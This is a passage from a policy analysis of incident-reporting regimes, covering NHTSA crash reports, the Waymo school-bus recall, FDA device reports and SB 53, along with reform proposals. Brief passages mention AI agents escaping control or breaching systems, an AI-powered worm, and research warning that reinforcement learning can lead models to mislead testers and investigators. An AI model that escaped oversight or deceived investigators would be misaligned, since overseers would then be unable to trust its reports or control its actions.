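| Investigate independently | Yes | Yes | No duty to | Can, but need not involve outsiders |
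| Order a correction or withdrawal | Yes | Yes | No, but the state can seek penalties | Yes |
| Publish findings | Monthly, with some details removed | Publishes individual reports | Anonymised summaries from 2027 | No duty to |
| Check that the fix worked | Yes, but slowly | Yes, for recalls | No duty to | Largely untested |

### Crash reports to NHTSA

Since 2021, NHTSA has required certain companies to report crashes that involve two kinds of technology. An automated driving system does all the driving under set conditions. Driver assistance, in the form the order covers, steers and controls speed while a human stays attentive. The duty applies if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the current rules, which took effect in June 2025:

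| Crash | Automated driving | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, an air bag opens, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or similar | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| A vehicle needs towing, with none of the above | Report within 5 days | No report |
| Other property damage | Report the next month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, the car hit something, or no other vehicle was involved | No report |

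The 2025 changes narrowed the order and reduced the work of following it. NHTSA dropped a one-day deadline for certain crashes, stopped asking companies to file when they had nothing to report, and removed most duplicate reporting. It expects roughly 110 companies to file about 9,600 reports a year and spend 19,208 hours on them instead of 31,319.

A company must report an alleged crash even if it has not verified the facts. Some commenters wanted independent verification first, but NHTSA refused because this would delay the reports. The agency compares the reports with police records, news stories and complaints, and investigates some cases itself.

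NHTSA's crash-reporting order does not require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. NHTSA describes the order as an early warning of defects rather than a way to compare companies, and says it can ask for mileage when it investigates. That works for NHTSA, but everyone else is left with crash counts they can't turn into rates. On the web page where it publishes the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, NHTSA also warns that a company whose cars transmit detailed crash data may report more crashes simply because it hears about more of them.

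Companies can also ask NHTSA to withhold the version of the automation system, whether the car was operating within its intended conditions, and the description of the crash. An outside analyst would need the version to see whether crashes rose after an update.

The 2025 changes also make trends harder to interpret. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that self-driving crashes fell from 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles, but part of that fall could be due to the rules becoming narrower halfway through 2025. To explain the whole fall, the new rules would have had to remove about 740 crashes from the count, which seems too many.

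### Waymo and the school buses

On 20 August 2025, the robotaxi company Waymo released software that changed how its cars predicted the behaviour of other road users. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a stopped school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing. Waymo gave this explanation in its later recall report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

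Waymo's own monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September. On the same day, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped school bus, close to children who were getting off, and the media reported it. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of that one news report. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the case, names one investigator, one reviewer and one approver. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought there had very likely been other cases.

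Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while analysing a rise in such events. The correction reached every car between 5 and 17 November. Meanwhile, the school district in Austin, Texas, was keeping its own count. On 20 November, according to The Washington Times, the district wrote to Waymo about 19 violations. It asked the company to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school.

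The district complained that five of the 19 incidents happened after Waymo's 5 November letter giving assurances about its software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of those cars may not have had the correction yet. On 24 November, an NHTSA official emailed Waymo to ask whether it had stopped driving at those times and whether it had a software fix (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

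Waymo decided on 2 December to recall 3,067 vehicles and filed the report on 10 December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. The recall required no further work because Waymo owned all the cars and had already updated them. NHTSA kept its investigation open and demanded answers by 20 January, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas*. By mid-January, Austin's count of illegal school-bus passings had reached 24, and the school district was still asking Waymo to stop driving at school times (Ekbatani 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*).

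The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents and issues recommendations, examined one of the later cases. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

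This violation had a different cause from the one in the recall report, so a correction to the software's handling of blocked buses could have worked perfectly and still not prevented it. An authority that only counted violations would have missed the difference and might have ordered another change to the wrong part of the system.

NHTSA opened a second inquiry on 9 November 2026 to find out whether the correction had worked, almost a year after it had reached every car. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the violations came after the correction, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). That is encouraging but weak evidence, because police do not cite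 every violation. Waymo's recall report listed 12 citations across all its cities, although Austin alone had recorded 19 violations.

Austin's count grew more slowly after the correction, with five new violations in the eight weeks after the district's letter, but schools were closed for part of that time. To measure the improvement, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars encountered before and after the update. Miles driven are a poor substitute because most involve no school bus.

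None of the violations was a crash, so NHTSA's reporting order did not require reports of them. The regulator acted on a news story and then on a school district's records. Its recall powers were useful once it knew about the problem, but it could not have learned of the problem through its main reporting system.

The case also shows the value of limiting a system's use while its maker looks for a fix. Waymo did this by changing the scope of its operations while it worked on a remedy for a later fault, in which its cars could enter closed motorway construction zones and keep driving at speed. The recall for that fault covered 3,871 units (NHTSA, 2026).

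### Device reports to the FDA

The FDA gives manufacturers 30 days to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused or contributed to. The same deadline applies to malfunctions that would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if they happened again, so manufacturers must report some near misses. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer.

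In these rules, a malfunction is a failure to meet the device's performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. This definition covers a pump that stops, but it may never cover a gradual decline in accuracy. Suppose the triage provider's specification allows 25 missed patients per thousand. A rise from 20 to 22 stays within the specification, so there is no obvious malfunction to report. If the specification allowed only 21, the same rise would breach it, but only someone with pooled labels would know.

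Babic and colleagues also examined the FDA's public database of device reports and could link fewer than 1,000 reports to AI devices authorised between 2010 and 2023. Nearly all of them concerned a handful of products, and many of the reports lacked basic information. Those products were not necessarily the most dangerous. A device that thousands of people use at home every day would produce many reports even if it were safe, while hospital software that misses a few extra tumours might produce none.

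In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect drift, but it proposed no new duties. For a device like the triage model, the most useful duty would be to report accuracy regularly by software version, together with the number of patients.

### Reports on general-purpose AI

In California, the cybersecurity centre of Cal OES runs the reporting portal and keeps submissions confidential. The public can't obtain the reports through records requests. According to CalMatters, a state news site, the governor and legislators can see the reports, but their copies may leave out details that companies call trade secrets. From 2027, Cal OES will publish a summary that doesn't identify the models involved.

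Anonymity is difficult when the law covers only a few developers. If the summary says what a model did and when, readers may be able to guess whose it was. Without those details, other developers can't check their own models for the same fault, and insurers can't use the summary to judge a particular company's risk, which Wei and Heim list as one use of incident reports.

SB 53 doesn't let Cal OES withdraw a model. Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani told CalMatters that the law's effect will depend heavily on the agencies that enforce it and the resources they get. Only three of the 13 companies his group had recently studied regularly reported incidents. New York's law creates a dedicated agency, DIGIT, to monitor incidents and enforce the rules, according to Matias and Zhang.

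The EU has stronger powers, but its information is more scattered. Mengesha and colleagues point out that nobody has a mandate to combine the reports that reach national authorities and the AI Office, or to share them with the public. The Commission will have many of these reports, but not most of those about injuries from medical AI. If the same general-purpose model contributed to a wrong triage ranking, a wrongful job rejection and a user's suicide, the three reports could easily end up in three different places.

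### What reformers propose

In its September 2026 policy brief, GovAI makes seven recommendations for frontier AI, mostly in response to the Hugging Face breach:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to attribute an AI agent's actions.
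5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Encourage early and candid reports by piloting safe harbours, which protect a company from some of the consequences of what it reports.
7. Require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

These recommendations would fill several gaps. The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach was voluntary, and GovAI says its limited scope left important questions unanswered. Neither California nor the EU requires an independent investigation. Attribution matters because a company that finds an intruder in its systems may not know it was an AI agent, let alone whose. The seventh recommendation would add a check that the fix worked. In Waymo's case, NHTSA took almost a year to begin such a check.

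None of the seven asks for exposure data, which for escaped agents would mean how many agents developers had run and for how long.

An earlier proposal, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came from a working group that California's governor set up in 2024. The group argues that reporting lets a regulator learn about harms that nobody thought to list in advance, can prompt companies to fix a fault before it becomes expensive, and can help government and industry coordinate their response. It considers reporting cheap compared with other kinds of regulation because companies pay only when an incident occurs.

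Like CSET, they would combine mandatory and voluntary reporting. The receiving agency would pass reports to whichever regulator already covers the subject, so a report about the triage model could go to a health regulator that has the power to act. An office like California's could then draw on other regulators' powers where it lacks its own, without a new law for every kind of harm.

They also suggest that a developer could earn an exemption from mandatory reporting by testing its product thoroughly before release and publishing a summary. The Waymo case is a strong argument against this. Its system had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, and the fault appeared with an update the following month. Extensive testing makes serious faults less likely, but a report of one is no less useful.

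The two proposals disagree about how broad the duty to report should be. GovAI wants to add near misses now, while Bommasani and colleagues would start with a small set of harms and expand it as the agency learns from the reports. A narrow start makes reports more consistent, but required reports won't tell the agency about events outside the duty. NHTSA would have had no school-bus cases to review if it had relied on required reports alone. If the duty is narrow, the agency therefore also needs a channel through which everyone else can report, and staff who read those reports.

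Matias and Zhang, of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, want to change which AI systems the law covers. New York's and California's laws apply to models that took a great deal of computing power to train. But in June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that AI models anyone can download could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. By early 2026, people had also deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents. Matias and Zhang would judge risk by how independently a system acts, where people use it and what tools it can control. The triage model would probably fall below a computing-power threshold, but its use in emergency departments would count under these criteria.

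They also recommend common standards for incident reports and the analysis that follows, and strong rules on conflicts of interest. They warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding certain results, can give it an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that there is no reliable way to minimise this. This affects any investigation that relies on asking a model what happened, and is a good reason to preserve logs that the model can't alter.

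### Objections to wider reporting

Reporting under NHTSA's order takes 19,208 hours a year, or about ten full-time employees across the whole industry, which is small for companies developing cars. But cars record a lot of data automatically, and a crash is easy to recognise. With AI, someone would often first have to establish whether the system contributed to the harm.

Authorities also need money. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that handling mandatory reports of cyber incidents will cost the US cybersecurity agency CISA billions of dollars over ten years. They expect the benefits to exceed this cost because cyberattacks are expensive. This may not be true of every kind of AI incident. If an authority has too few staff to read the reports, companies would still bear the cost of reporting, with little of the benefit.

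In May 2026, NHTSA declined to require reports of near misses, partly because of the burden. That concern is reasonable if companies must report every near miss, but the burden depends heavily on which ones the law covers. NHTSA expects about 2,800 of the more serious self-driving crashes a year. If there were 300 near misses for each crash, the highest ratio cited earlier, and each report took two hours, companies would spend about 1.7 million hours a year on reports. If companies had been required to report only traffic citations for passing a stopped school bus, Waymo would have filed 12 reports, which would have taken about 24 hours.

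Companies also worry that they will incriminate themselves. A candid report explains what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards were inadequate. Hoefer observes that this information could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. A safe harbour could stop a court from using the report as evidence while leaving other evidence available. The woman with the brain bleed could still sue using her hospital records. But if the protection covered the conduct itself, a company could escape responsibility for a serious failure by reporting it promptly.

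Another solution is to have one body collect reports and another enforce the rules, as in American aviation, though the body that collects reports then can't order a fix. Wei and Heim treat the choice between a regulator and a non-regulatory agency as a basic design decision. NHTSA reduces the problem more simply for the first report by requiring companies to report allegations whether or not they agree with them, so a company doesn't admit fault by filing.

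Trade secrets are a weaker objection to reporting than to publication. Bommasani and colleagues argue that companies can share sensitive information with a government at little risk if the government keeps it secure, and that publishing what competitors already know does them little harm. NHTSA's experience suggests that an authority should decide in advance which fields companies may withhold. NHTSA allows only three, while California lets companies label information as a trade secret more freely. An authority could also replace each version number with a code, so that analysts could see that crashes rose after a particular update without learning what the update contained.

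The security risk is more serious, because a detailed account of how an agent escaped could help someone repeat it. Bommasani and colleagues recommend publishing general information about risks, but reporting specific vulnerabilities first to the companies that can fix them. This is normal practice in computer security, but it works less well for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't force users to install a fix. The authority's own files would also attract attackers, so it would need good security before asking companies for details of vulnerabilities.

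Too many trivial reports could hide the important ones. NHTSA found that reports of minor bumps rarely led to useful action, so it introduced the $1,000 threshold. A severity threshold works poorly for the triage model, though, because almost all the cases that make up the model's decline look minor. For harms like these, authorities could ask for totals instead of individual accounts. Each month, the provider could submit one row per hospital with the model version, the number of patients triaged, the number of rankings that nurses overruled and the results of the latest audit. Those 200 rows would take far less time to read than 3,000 descriptions of near misses, and they would include the exposure data that incident reports usually lack.
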